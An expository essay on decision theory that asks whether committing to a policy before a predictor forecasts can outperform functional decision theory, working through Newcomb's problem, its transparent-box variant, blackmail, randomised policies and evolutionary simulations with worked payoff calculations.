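# Whether committing to a strategy before a predictor predicts can do better than functional decision theory

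## Predictors, policies and the argument that no commitment beats FDT

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. The disagreement is sharpest when someone forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses, because the agent can then often gain by committing to a choice in advance. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a theory of that name (FDT) and claim that an agent who follows it loses nothing by not committing, because it already acts as it would have committed itself to act.

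### A borrowed car

Ana wants to borrow Ben's car for a weekend. Having it is worth $300 to her, and filling the tank before she returns it would cost her $50. Ben can't make her fill it, but he has known her for years and will lend her the car only if he expects it back full. Ana leaves the country on Monday and wouldn't feel guilty about not filling the tank, so only the money matters to her.

Ben is a predictor: he forecasts Ana's choice and sets her payoffs according to his forecast. (A computer program could do the same job.) A policy is a rule that gives the agent's act for each thing it might observe, such as "if Ben hands me the keys, fill the tank; if he refuses, take the bus". A commitment, which much of the literature calls a pre-commitment, is a step that binds the agent to a policy in advance. Ana could leave $80 with Ben on Friday, which he would return when he saw a full tank.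 She could still leave the tank empty, but it would cost her the deposit. Game theorists often count an agent as committed once the penalty for departing from the policy outweighs the gain, as Chris_Leong notes in *Pre-Commitment*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki. According to the same entry, a commitment is useful with a predictor only if it is legible to the predictor and the agent actually follows through. Chris_Leong also distinguishes formal commitments, such as a deposit or rewritten source code, from "effective" ones, which the case for FDT relies on. In a deterministic world, an agent is in a sense committed all along to whatever it will do, and a good enough observer could tell what that is.

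Suppose Ben's error rate is 0.1, so whichever policy Ana has, there is a 10% chance that he thinks she has the other one. If her policy is to fill the tank, she has a 90% chance of getting the car and gains $250 if she does, so the policy is worth 0.9 × $250 = $225. If her policy is to return the car empty, she gets it only when Ben misjudges her, so the policy is worth 0.1 × $300 = $30. On Thursday, she would therefore much rather have the policy of filling the tank. But on Sunday, when she already has the car, she ends up with $250 if she fills the tank and $300 if she doesn't.

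### CDT, EDT and FDT

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule: choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. In the formal version that Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe, the agent draws a graph of what causes what, cuts the links between its own act and the causes of that act, sets the act to each option in turn and follows the consequences forward. Yudkowsky and Soares write the result as the act a with the highest

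E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x ),

where V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and "do" marks the cutting and setting. If Ana follows CDT she drives past the pump, since nothing she does on Sunday can reach back to Ben's decision on Friday. The same reasoning makes a CDT agent defect against its own exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein give each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating yields 2p and defecting 2p + 1, whatever p may be. Both copies reason this way, and both end up with 1.

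Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that, taken as evidence, goes with the highest expected value. The agent conditions on the act as it would on any other evidence, without any cutting, and maximises E( V | OBS = x, ACT = a ). An EDT agent cooperates with its copy, because cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates too, and 2 is better than 1. At the pump, though, it does the same as a CDT agent, because Ana already knows that she has the car and filling the tank would tell her nothing more about Ben. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate a separate problem for EDT with a letter about termites. An honest and infallible predictor writes to a homeowner if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites (damage: $1,000,000) and she will not pay. An EDT agent pays, because paying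 is evidence that the house is sound. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites, so a CDT agent keeps the money.

Functional decision theory is the rule: choose the output of one's decision procedure that has the best results wherever that procedure is run or modelled. The agent treats its choice as the answer that a fixed mathematical function returns, and asks how the world would look if that function returned something else. In the formula of Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT(P, G, x) is the act a with the highest

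E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ).

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is again the observation. The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears inside its own definition. This causes no problem because the inner one is a variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever the procedure will output, and the agent can reason about it without knowing its value. Compared with the CDT formula, the agent now intervenes on the output of its procedure instead of on its bodily act, and x is a label on the variable instead of a condition. An FDT agent cooperates with its copy because the same output determines both acts. It ignores the termite letter's demand because no output of its procedure changes the state of the house. It also fills the tank at the pump, for a reason that needs more explanation.

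### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky and Soares picture two calculators, each working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, and they may be on opposite sides of the globe and have completely different designs. Yet someone who reads 7336 on one can be nearly sure that the other will also show 7336, because both displays depend on the same arithmetic. Subjunctive dependence is the relation between two systems whose behaviour depends on the same function, as an agent and an accurate model of it do. Causation is a special case, as when a scribe copies down the display and would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidence does not count. If two calculators both happen to be pink, one would still have been pink if the other had been green.

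If Ben forecasts by going through Ana's reasoning in his head, he is like the other calculator. When she supposes that her procedure outputs "drive past", she must also suppose that Ben reached the same output when he rehearsed her reasoning, and that he probably kept his keys. A cosmic ray may cause an error in a calculator, and Ben may misread his friend, but these possibilities weaken the dependence without removing it. Soares and Fallenstein think it is prudent to cooperate even with a player who makes the same choice as you only 90% of the time. With their payoffs, cooperating then yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

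The difficulty with this notion is that a function has only one output for a given input, so asking what would follow if it had another means reasoning from a contradiction. Barnett's Oxford philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, argues that because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, an FDT agent could "prove" that whichever option it likes brings untold riches. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that people routinely reason sensibly about false mathematical claims, and that their formula takes the graph G as given, so the agent never has to derive anything from the contradiction. They call the question of how an agent could discover the right graph perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. It is clear what depends on what in the case of Ben and Ana, but when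 it is unclear whether a predictor runs anything like the agent's procedure, the formula gives no answer until someone draws the graph.

### Acts or policies, before or after looking

The published formula ranks acts rather than whole policies. After observing x, the agent compares the possible outputs for x alone and leaves unchanged its beliefs about what its procedure would output on other observations. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a simplification and say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy and then looks up what it prescribes for x. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, also note that the published theory selects a single output, but for simplicity they treat it as selecting a whole policy. In the notation above, an agent that selects a whole policy chooses the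 π that maximises E( V | do(POLICY = π) ).

A single predictor is enough to make the act form and the policy form of FDT differ, although Yudkowsky and Soares know of a difference only in dilemmas with several agents. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent sees a red card or a green one, and the agent then says yes or no. Saying no earns $1 immediately. Beforehand, an infallible predictor has paid the agent $100 if it would say yes to both colours. Always saying yes is worth $100, always saying no is worth $1, and saying yes to only one colour is worth 50 cents on average. An agent using the act form that sees red and expects it would have said no to green compares 50 cents for yes with $1 for no, and says no. It reasons the same way when it sees green, so its expectation was correct. If it had expected to say yes to green, it would have said yes to red, and that expectation would also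 have been correct. An agent using the policy form compares all four policies, so it always says yes and gets the $100.

Both forms use the agent's expectation from before it looked. A CDT agent who sees x updates its probabilities on x. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an FDT agent instead responds to x by changing which variable it intervenes on. One formula in a worked example where the agent can see into a box is slightly misleading, because it includes "OBS = full", as though the agent had updated on seeing a full box. The calculations below it still give weight to the box being empty, so the agent cannot have updated.

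Their blackmail example leaves no doubt. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim wires her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Let 0.0009 be the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A victim with the policy of paying always gets the letter and always loses $1,000; a victim with the policy of refusing gets it 0.09% of the time and loses $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, letter in hand, knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her. If she took the expectation after reading the letter, she would compare $1,000 with $1,000,000 and pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. This must be a slip for 0.11%, since the break-even point is 0.1%.)

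Ana's case depends on the same detail. Before Ben decides, filling the tank is worth $225 to her and driving past is worth $30. Once she has the keys, filling the tank is worth $250 and driving past is worth $300. Choosing between policies would not help her if she still conditioned on having the keys. MacDermott and colleagues stress that to act as it would have committed to act, an agent has to choose a policy and also stop conditioning on what it has observed. They call this combination updatelessness. It does not settle how far back "before" lies, because the formula takes P and x as separate inputs and does not specify which of the things an agent has learned belong in P and which in x.

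### The general argument

V(π) is the expected value of having policy π, calculated before the agent makes its observation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) define a similar quantity, the ex ante expected utility of a policy, which is the average final utility over all the ways the problem can unfold, given that the agent has that policy. They condition on the policy, as EDT does, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on it. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the two methods seem to give different results only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

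In its policy form, FDT selects the policy π* with the highest V. Someone who commits beforehand commits to some policy π, and V(π) ≤ V(π*) because π* has the highest value, so the commitment can do as well as FDT but no better. For Ana, committing to fill the tank and following FDT without any commitment are both worth $225.

The argument is mathematically trivial, because no member of a set exceeds the maximum. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that if it is rational to commit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had, and that commitments take foresight and use up resources that an FDT agent saves. They offer no proof, and report only that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. The argument also concerns averages, so FDT can still do worse in a particular case. When a blackmailer misjudges his victim,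 which is rare, she loses $1,000,000 by refusing, and almost any policy of paying would have served her better.

The inequality requires the same V and the same list of policies on both sides, which amounts to four assumptions. The classic cases that test them are Newcomb's problem, the Bomb problem and variants of both. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor makes a large sum available only to agents it expects to leave a small sum behind. In the Bomb problem, the agent sees signs that the predictor has erred.

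(1) Every policy that one could commit to is among those FDT compares. This assumption fails for the act form in the cards example, because an agent who uses that form never compares the four policies. For the policy form, meeting the assumption is mostly a matter of listing every policy. Since a rule with an exception is still a policy, the list should include a hybrid policy, which follows FDT's usual advice unless the agent sees what looks like a mistaken prediction. It should also include policies that use a coin toss. MacDermott and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, but they let the agent randomise by giving it a source of randomness to observe.

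(2) Results depend only on the policy, not on how or when the agent came to have it. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. A problem in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT is unfair. They admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely. For example, somebody might keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish whoever acts as the copy does. The FDT agent would always lose, even though the punishment depends only on acts.

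Failures are easy to find in more everyday cases. If Ana leaves her $80 deposit, Ben no longer has to guess and is certain to lend the car. She then clears $250 instead of an average of $225, with the same policy at the pump. Barnett discusses a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550, with $100 off for anyone who sent in a form the year before. Someone who cannot remember whether she sent the form, and thinks she did with probability p, expects to gain 100p − 50 dollars from joining. When p is below one half she should not join, even if sending the form and joining would have been sensible. One can reply that the best policy would itself include sending the form or leaving the deposit. Barnett gives this reply to Derek Parfit's example of a householder who swallows a drug that makes him visibly immune to a robber's threats. The robber cannot read minds, so the drug is the only signal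 he will believe, and the best policy begins with taking it. The reply works as long as the agent who follows FDT had the same opportunity.

(3) The agent uses the same probabilities when it acts as it would have used when committing. In the blackmail case, refusing is the best policy only if the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay is below 0.1%. Someone who commits to refusing when she puts that chance at 0.09%, and later raises her estimate to 0.11%, is bound to a policy she would no longer choose. The date of commitment also matters to agents who judge commitments by their causal effects. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from the agent's DNA at birth, CDT gives the agent no reason after that to commit to the act the predictor rewards, because the commitment would come too late to affect the forecast.

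(4) Working out the best policy takes no resources and does not alter the prediction. Barnett explicitly makes the usual idealisation that the agent has unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the maximisation would be intractable with a realistic model of the world, and they study very small models because they expect bounded agents to show similar strengths and weaknesses. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat and for which some options take more computation than others, so thinking can harm it. The effect on the prediction is harder to track. Ben forecasts by following Ana's thoughts, and if she spends Friday working out what he will conclude, he has to follow that reasoning too.

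## Newcomb's problem: committing before and after the prediction

Ana knows what Ben decided by the time she reaches the pump. In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing the predictor's decision, which makes it a simpler case for comparing a commitment made before the prediction with one made after it. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and Nozick heard it from a friend of Newcomb's in 1963. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers.

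A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take just the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already forecast her choice and left. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. The agent knows these rules but not the forecast. In Nozick's version, the predictor has never been wrong as far as she knows, and his forecast is almost certainly right. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of his past forecasts were correct.

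People tend to find the answer obvious, but they disagree about what it is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% of respondents favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

### What each choice is worth

Let ε be the probability that the forecast is wrong, assumed to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. If ε is 0.01, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing yields $1,000 for certain and the million only if the predictor errs, so it is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 for one-boxing in one calculation and $990,000 in another, but only the second figure follows from their probabilities.) The two choices are worth the same when ε is 0.4995, so one-boxing is worth more whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

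The assumption that ε is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers is important. If 99 agents in 100 two-box, a predictor who always predicts two-boxing is right 99% of the time, yet every one-boxer leaves with nothing. One-boxing means giving up $1,000, a thousandth of the million, so it is worth more on average only if a one-boxer's chance of finding the million is more than 0.1 percentage points higher than a two-boxer's. When ε is 0.01 for both, the difference is 98 percentage points.

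A CDT agent ignores the gap, because her choice doesn't cause the box to be full or empty. She takes both boxes, which is worth $1,000 more to her whatever the chance that the box is full, just as defecting against her copy was always worth 1 more. An EDT agent one-boxes because one-boxing is good evidence that the million is there. An FDT agent one-boxes because the predictor has modelled her decision procedure, which is the same reason she would fill Ben's tank.

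An FDT agent who has decided to one-box is 99% sure that the million is in front of her, so one might object that she may as well take the other box too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that for her to take it, the same procedure would have to return a different output on the same input, and the predictor would then most likely have forecast that output instead. The objection is a form of the dominance argument, which holds the contents of the box fixed while the choice varies, so that two-boxing is always $1,000 better. They reply that every theory has its own notion of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed, and that one-boxing is better if the match between forecast and choice is held fixed. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that dominance alone refutes FDT, but it doesn't refute CDT, because a causal decision theorist rejects holding that match fixed.

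### Paying to be bound

Suppose an agent can buy a device that will physically prevent her from taking the transparent box, and that it takes effect before the predictor makes his forecast. Suppose too that he forecasts bound agents with the same 99% accuracy as everyone else. A CDT agent who foresees that she would otherwise take both boxes expects $11,000 without the device and $990,000 with it. Binding herself now would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, so even by causal reasoning she should pay up to $979,000 for the device.

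After the forecast, the same device can no longer put money in the box, and it would cost her the $1,000 she could otherwise pick up. She would have to be paid at least $1,000 to accept it. Her situation is awkward because the device makes her do the same thing whether she accepts it before or after the forecast, and only the date differs.

An FDT agent would one-box anyway, so a device of this kind adds nothing before the forecast or after it, and she expects $990,000 without paying for it. The same goes for an EDT agent who expects to one-box. (Yudkowsky and Soares note an exception: an EDT agent who is already certain that she will two-box can't condition on one-boxing, and so she two-boxes.)

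The comparison changes if the predictor can inspect the device and never misreads it, because he then always fills the box for a bound agent. A CDT agent would pay up to $989,000 for such a device, and an FDT agent would pay up to $10,000, because it would remove the 1% chance that the predictor misjudges her. If the predictor is right about agents without the device only 60% of the time, an FDT agent without it expects $600,000, and the device would raise that to $1,000,000. So a commitment that the predictor can check may be worth a great deal even to an FDT agent, as Ana's deposit was worth something to her.

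Yudkowsky and Soares also use offers of this kind to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the similar smoking lesion problem, in which an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000, so the numbers match those in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Causal decision theorists have argued that one-boxing is irrational in the same way. But a CDT agent would eagerly bind herself to one-box before the prediction, and would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, even before the cancer develops. Committing to one-box makes a full box much more likely, while committing not to smoke does nothing for her health and deprives her of a pleasure worth $1,000.

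The test is persuasive because it uses only causal reasoning that both sides accept. It shows that the agent's policy affects the forecast but not the lesion. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still two-box, because by the time the agent stands in front of the boxes, her choice has no effect on the forecast.

### Son of CDT

A CDT agent who expects to meet many predictors would do better to rewrite her own decision procedure once than to buy a device each time. The agent she would become is usually called Son of CDT. It differs from an FDT agent because CDT recommends a successor whose behaviour depends on the date of the rewrite.

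Suppose she rewrites herself on 1 June and will play Newcomb's problem twice in December. The first predictor works from a brain scan taken in May, and the second from a scan taken in July. On 1 June she compares possible successors by the causal effects of creating each one. The May scan already exists and she can't alter it, so a successor that two-boxes against the first predictor will end up $1,000 richer than one that doesn't. The July scan will record whatever successor she creates. If that successor one-boxes against the second predictor, it has a 99% chance of finding a full box, compared with 1% otherwise. She therefore creates an agent that takes both boxes in the first game and one box in the second.

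If the May scan is good enough to reveal how she will rewrite herself, the first predictor also forecasts correctly 99% of the time. Son of CDT then expects $11,000 from him and $990,000 from the second predictor, an average of $500,500 per game. An agent who followed FDT all along expects $990,000 from each. The date of the forecast makes no difference. If the first predictor waited until November to forecast but still used only the May scan, Son of CDT would still take both boxes. The predictor who works from DNA at birth is the extreme case, because no agent can rewrite itself early enough to influence him.

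Many predictors would use both old and new information. The successor then one-boxes if the rewrite can still raise the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, the same threshold as before. So even a predictor who relies almost wholly on the May scan will face a one-boxer if he gives the July scan a little weight.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this behaviour makes CDT a weak candidate for the correct theory of rational choice, because CDT recommends that agents stop using it in future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Whether or not such inconsistency is rational, a commitment made on 1 June earns the agent no more money than FDT does. The two earn the same when the predictor's information is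 recent, and FDT earns far more when it is old.

### Commitment without the cost

These sums support the claim that an FDT agent gets the benefit of a commitment without having to make one. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calls this "costless commitment". He finds it odd that a CDT agent should have to pay to have fewer options, when a rational agent ought to be able to ignore the bad ones. He adds that FDT is a better substitute for a commitment the more accurate the predictor is. With the 60% predictor, FDT costs nothing but yields $400,000 less than a commitment the predictor could inspect.

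Topper tests FDT by letting simulated agents compete and reproduce. In each generation, the agents play a game 100 times and the program adds up their winnings. It then copies 1% of the population, favouring agents with high totals, and removes 1%, with low totals making removal more likely. It also assigns a random type to 0.1% of the population, so a type that has died out can reappear.

Topper's version of Newcomb's problem uses two transparent boxes, and an agent who finds the large box empty takes the small sum. Half of the 3,000 agents start with CDT and half with FDT. The large reward is 10,000, the small one is 1,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. By his formulas, an FDT agent expects 9,910 per game and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT agents take over so quickly that starting every agent with CDT makes no visible difference to the population after 200 generations. He then draws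 the rewards at random, and the accuracy at random between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly takes over in three of six such runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three is 68.9%. When the predictor is too inaccurate or the rewards are too similar for one-boxing to pay, FDT agents take both boxes just as CDT agents do, and neither type has an advantage.

The simulation also includes a prisoner's dilemma in which each of 10,000 agents receives a signal about the other player's type. Mutual cooperation gives each player 7 and mutual defection gives each 4, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. The population starts with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, FDT agents, and defectors representing CDT agents. If the signal is right 90% of the time, an FDT agent cooperates only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation, the expected payoff per game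 is 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and FDT agents come to dominate the population. FDT agents always defect and do no better than CDT agents when the signal's accuracy is 60% or below, but they eventually win when it is about 65%.

CDT survives in Topper's third game, in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. His CDT agents ignore one another when they estimate the average, which disadvantages them while some players are still guessing at random. Once the random guessers are gone, FDT and CDT agents both guess zero. Topper acknowledges that his model of CDT agents in this game is rather shallow.

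Topper programmed the predictor to respond to what each agent would do and gave the FDT agents a true account of its accuracy. Their higher average follows from the formulas under those settings, and reproduction in proportion to winnings then increases their share of the population, so the results are not independent evidence that FDT is correct. The simulation is useful mainly against the complaint that "winning" is vague, because it defines success as average winnings over many games and counts the results. The transparent boxes make little difference to the averages, which would be 9,900 and 1,100 with opaque boxes and the same rewards.

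A more serious limitation for the question of commitment is that none of his agents can pay to commit. Suppose we added CDT agents who pay a fee before each forecast to bind themselves to one-boxing. With opaque boxes, they would earn 9,900 minus the fee, and FDT agents would gradually replace them. If the predictor could inspect the commitment, they would earn 10,000 minus the fee and outgrow FDT agents without this option whenever the fee was below 100.

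### A profitable disposition and a rational act

Some critics accept nearly all of this arithmetic and still deny that an agent should take only one box. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that an agent who knows what is coming should bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, if she can. But he thinks that binding turns her later self into an automaton that carries out a plan. She takes one box and becomes rich, but she doesn't decide to take one box. On his view, a rational agent may therefore end up one-boxing, although nobody can rationally decide to one-box.

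This distinction is easy to miss when the agent hears about the game in advance, because all sides then advise the same preparation. It matters in the standard version, where she learns of the predictor only after he has made his prediction. She might have protected herself by resolving years earlier to one-box in any Newcomb problem. Schwarz doubts that this would be wise without knowing which predictors she is likely to meet, since some might reward people for being two-boxers.

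*On Functional Decision Theory*, an earlier post by Schwarz, sets out the more general principle behind his position, which is that it can be better for someone to be irrational. Decision theorists have long accepted this for cases such as an opponent who rewards people known to act against their own interests. Schwarz, who had refereed the FDT paper for a journal, disputes its claim that FDT agents do better. He argues that the answer depends on how one measures success. One measure compares agents who face the same choice in the same circumstances. Among agents with a full opaque box, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. Among agents with an empty one, two-boxers leave with $1,000 and one-boxers with nothing. Another measure also counts how an agent's disposition affects the choices she gets to face. Schwarz agrees that this makes sense, and compares it to asking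 which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent that is to do well over its whole life. But he doesn't think the answer tells the agent what to choose once she is in a particular situation.

Schwarz also points out that an engineer could often get the same benefits by changing what the agent cares about. A CDT agent who cares about her fellow prisoner will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and a proud one will refuse to pay a blackmailer. He concedes that his agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

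Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge that the predictor merely rewards irrationality. They agree that one can invent a problem to reward any foolish rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. But that rule does badly on almost every other problem, so we have other grounds for calling it foolish, whereas calling one-boxing foolish assumes what is in dispute. They also say that Newcomb's problem, unlike the alphabetical one, is fair in their sense, because anyone can earn the million by predictably taking one box, for whatever reason.

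The reply succeeds against the claim that Newcomb's problem is rigged in favour of FDT. It is weaker against Schwarz's distinction, since he can agree that the predictor responds only to acts and still hold that the act that earned the million was a mistake. The disagreement is then about whether to judge a choice by V, the expected value of the agent's policy before the forecast, or by what the choice brings about afterwards. The claim that no commitment beats FDT uses V. By that measure, an FDT agent who first hears of the problem after the forecast still expects $990,000, while a CDT agent, who has missed her chance to commit, expects $11,000.

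### Choosing at random

Besides the two policies considered so far, the agent could randomize, for instance by one-boxing with probability 0.51. Assume that the predictor knows this probability exactly but can't foresee the outcome of the draw. Her expected winnings are $1,000,000 times the chance that the box is full, plus $1,000 times the chance that she takes both boxes. The second term is 0.49 × $1,000 = $490. The first depends on how the predictor fills the box when the agent randomizes, which short statements of the problem often leave out.

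| How the predictor treats the opaque box | One-boxing with probability 0.51 | Always one-boxing | What the policy form of FDT selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills it if one-boxing is the likelier act | $1,000,490 | $1,000,000 | A mixture just above one half |
| Leaves it empty for anyone who randomises | $490 | $1,000,000 | Always one-boxing |
| Fills it with the probability that she one-boxes | $510,490 | $1,000,000 | Always one-boxing |

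If the predictor predicts whichever act is likelier, the mixture is worth $490 more than ordinary one-boxing. The difference is the same if he misjudges which act is likelier 1% of the time, when the mixture is worth $990,490 and one-boxing $990,000. A CDT agent who could commit before the prediction would choose the mixture. So would an FDT agent, if mixtures are among the options she compares, and Topper's account of FDT explicitly includes them. An FDT agent who considered only pure one-boxing and pure two-boxing would do $490 worse than someone who committed to the mixture, because her list of policies would be incomplete.

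There is no best mixture here. Lowering the probability of one-boxing from 0.51 towards one half brings the expected value closer to $1,000,500, but at exactly one half neither act is likelier, so the rule doesn't determine a prediction. If the predictor leaves the box empty in a tie, then for any probability above one half, a slightly lower one that is still above one half does better, so neither an FDT agent nor someone making a commitment can choose the best policy. At 0.51, though, either of them is within $10 of the limit.

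A limited source of randomness removes this difficulty, but the act form of FDT then has the same trouble it had with the red and green cards. Suppose the agent draws one of 100 numbered cards before choosing, and the predictor fills the box if she would one-box on more than half of them. The policy form finds her best policy, which is to one-box on 51 cards and two-box on the other 49. If an agent using the act form expects to two-box on the other 99 cards, changing her choice on one card can't produce a majority, so she two-boxes on every card and gets $1,000.

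Nozick stipulates that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the agent will consciously randomise, whether by tossing a coin or by letting her choice depend on whether the next thing she sees is blue. The mixture is then worth only $490, less than the $1,000 for plain two-boxing. An FDT agent one-boxes every time, and nobody could do better by committing to a mixture.

If the predictor instead fills the box with a probability equal to her probability of one-boxing, each percentage point she takes away from one-boxing costs her $10,000 on average and gains her $10, so she should again one-box every time. The averages would be the same if he could foresee the draw itself and fill the box accordingly. If she one-boxed with probability 0.51, for example, she would get $1,000,000 with probability 0.51 and $1,000 with probability 0.49.

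An agent who isn't sure which rule the predictor follows has little reason to randomize. Suppose she thinks the predictor probably goes by the likelier act but may follow Nozick's rule. The mixture can gain her $490 but may cost her nearly the whole million, so it is worth choosing only if she puts the chance of Nozick's rule below 0.049%. Above that figure, an FDT agent and an agent choosing a commitment in advance would both always take one box.

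## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes: acting on what the agent sees

When both boxes are transparent, the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses, which she can't do when its box is opaque. She can therefore adopt a policy of doing one thing if the million is there and another if it isn't. Such a policy can include an exception for cases in which the predictor seems to have misjudged her.

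MacDermott and colleagues credit this variant to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), while Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006). Both credits may be fair, because MacDermott and colleagues also cite Drescher for a more exact account of what the predictor forecasts.

### What the predictor has to forecast

Some statements of the problem keep the old rule that the predictor fills the large box if and only if he predicts that the agent will one-box. MacDermott and colleagues explain why this rule fails once she can see whether the box is full. Suppose her policy is to take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. If he predicts one-boxing, he fills the box and she takes both. If he predicts two-boxing, he leaves it empty and she takes one. He is wrong either way, which contradicts the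 assumption that he is reliable. Under the reverse policy, one box if the large one is full and both if it is empty, either prediction would come true, so the rule doesn't determine which one he makes.

One remedy, which MacDermott and colleagues find in the work of the philosopher Meacham, is to stipulate that nobody has a policy that would falsify the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the other remedy, from Drescher, in which the predictor fills the box if and only if he predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. He is then predicting one part of her policy. Her policy doesn't change with what she sees, so his prediction no longer depends on itself, and he can be 99% accurate whatever her policy is.

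We call this the full-box version. In this version, the predictor has a probability ε = 0.01 of being wrong about what the agent would do if she saw a full box, whatever her policy.

### Why CDT and EDT agents both want to be bound

An agent who sees the million can leave with $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. If the large box is empty, she can leave with nothing or $1,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes in either case, as she does when the large box is opaque. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box because doing so is evidence that it is full. When she can already see what is inside, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so she takes both boxes too.

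The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the large box empty for both agents. MacDermott and colleagues calculate each agent's expected winnings as 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. (Their footnote mistakenly has $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000, but the total is right.) If either agent could commit beforehand to taking only the large box when it is full, while staying free to take both when it is empty, she would expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,010 for the commitment.

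A CDT agent has to commit before the prediction, as with an opaque box, but an EDT agent can wait until just before she looks, provided the predictor is also good at foreseeing late commitments. Committing then is still good evidence that he has filled the box. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says she needs to fully understand the situation and have a chance to commit before she learns what the boxes contain. If she first hears of the game when the boxes are already in view, she can't meet either condition.

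An EDT agent would also pay for a blindfold. If the predictor foresees the blindfold and predicts what she will do while wearing it, she faces the opaque problem, where she one-boxes and expects $990,000. The blindfold is then worth $979,000 to her. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT because they think a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something.

These figures also affect an older argument about wealth. One-boxers taunted two-boxers by asking why, if they were so clever, they weren't rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved it for irrational people. He conceded that an EDT agent need not accept this answer. By her standards, expecting the predictor to have rewarded an option richly enough makes that option rational, so she can't believe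 while deliberating that the reward has gone to irrationality. She loses this advantage when the boxes are transparent. Before she looks, she can foresee that she will rationally take both boxes and will probably be poor as a result. MacDermott and colleagues therefore direct the taunt at EDT as well as CDT.

### Ten dollars from the predictor's mistakes

An FDT agent one-boxes when she sees the million. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate her expected payoffs, with q as the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty. If her procedure's output for a full box is "one-box", she expects $990,000 plus $10q, because 1% of the time the predictor misjudges her and she faces an empty box. If the output is "two-box", she expects $10,010 plus $990q, so one-boxing is far better whatever q is.

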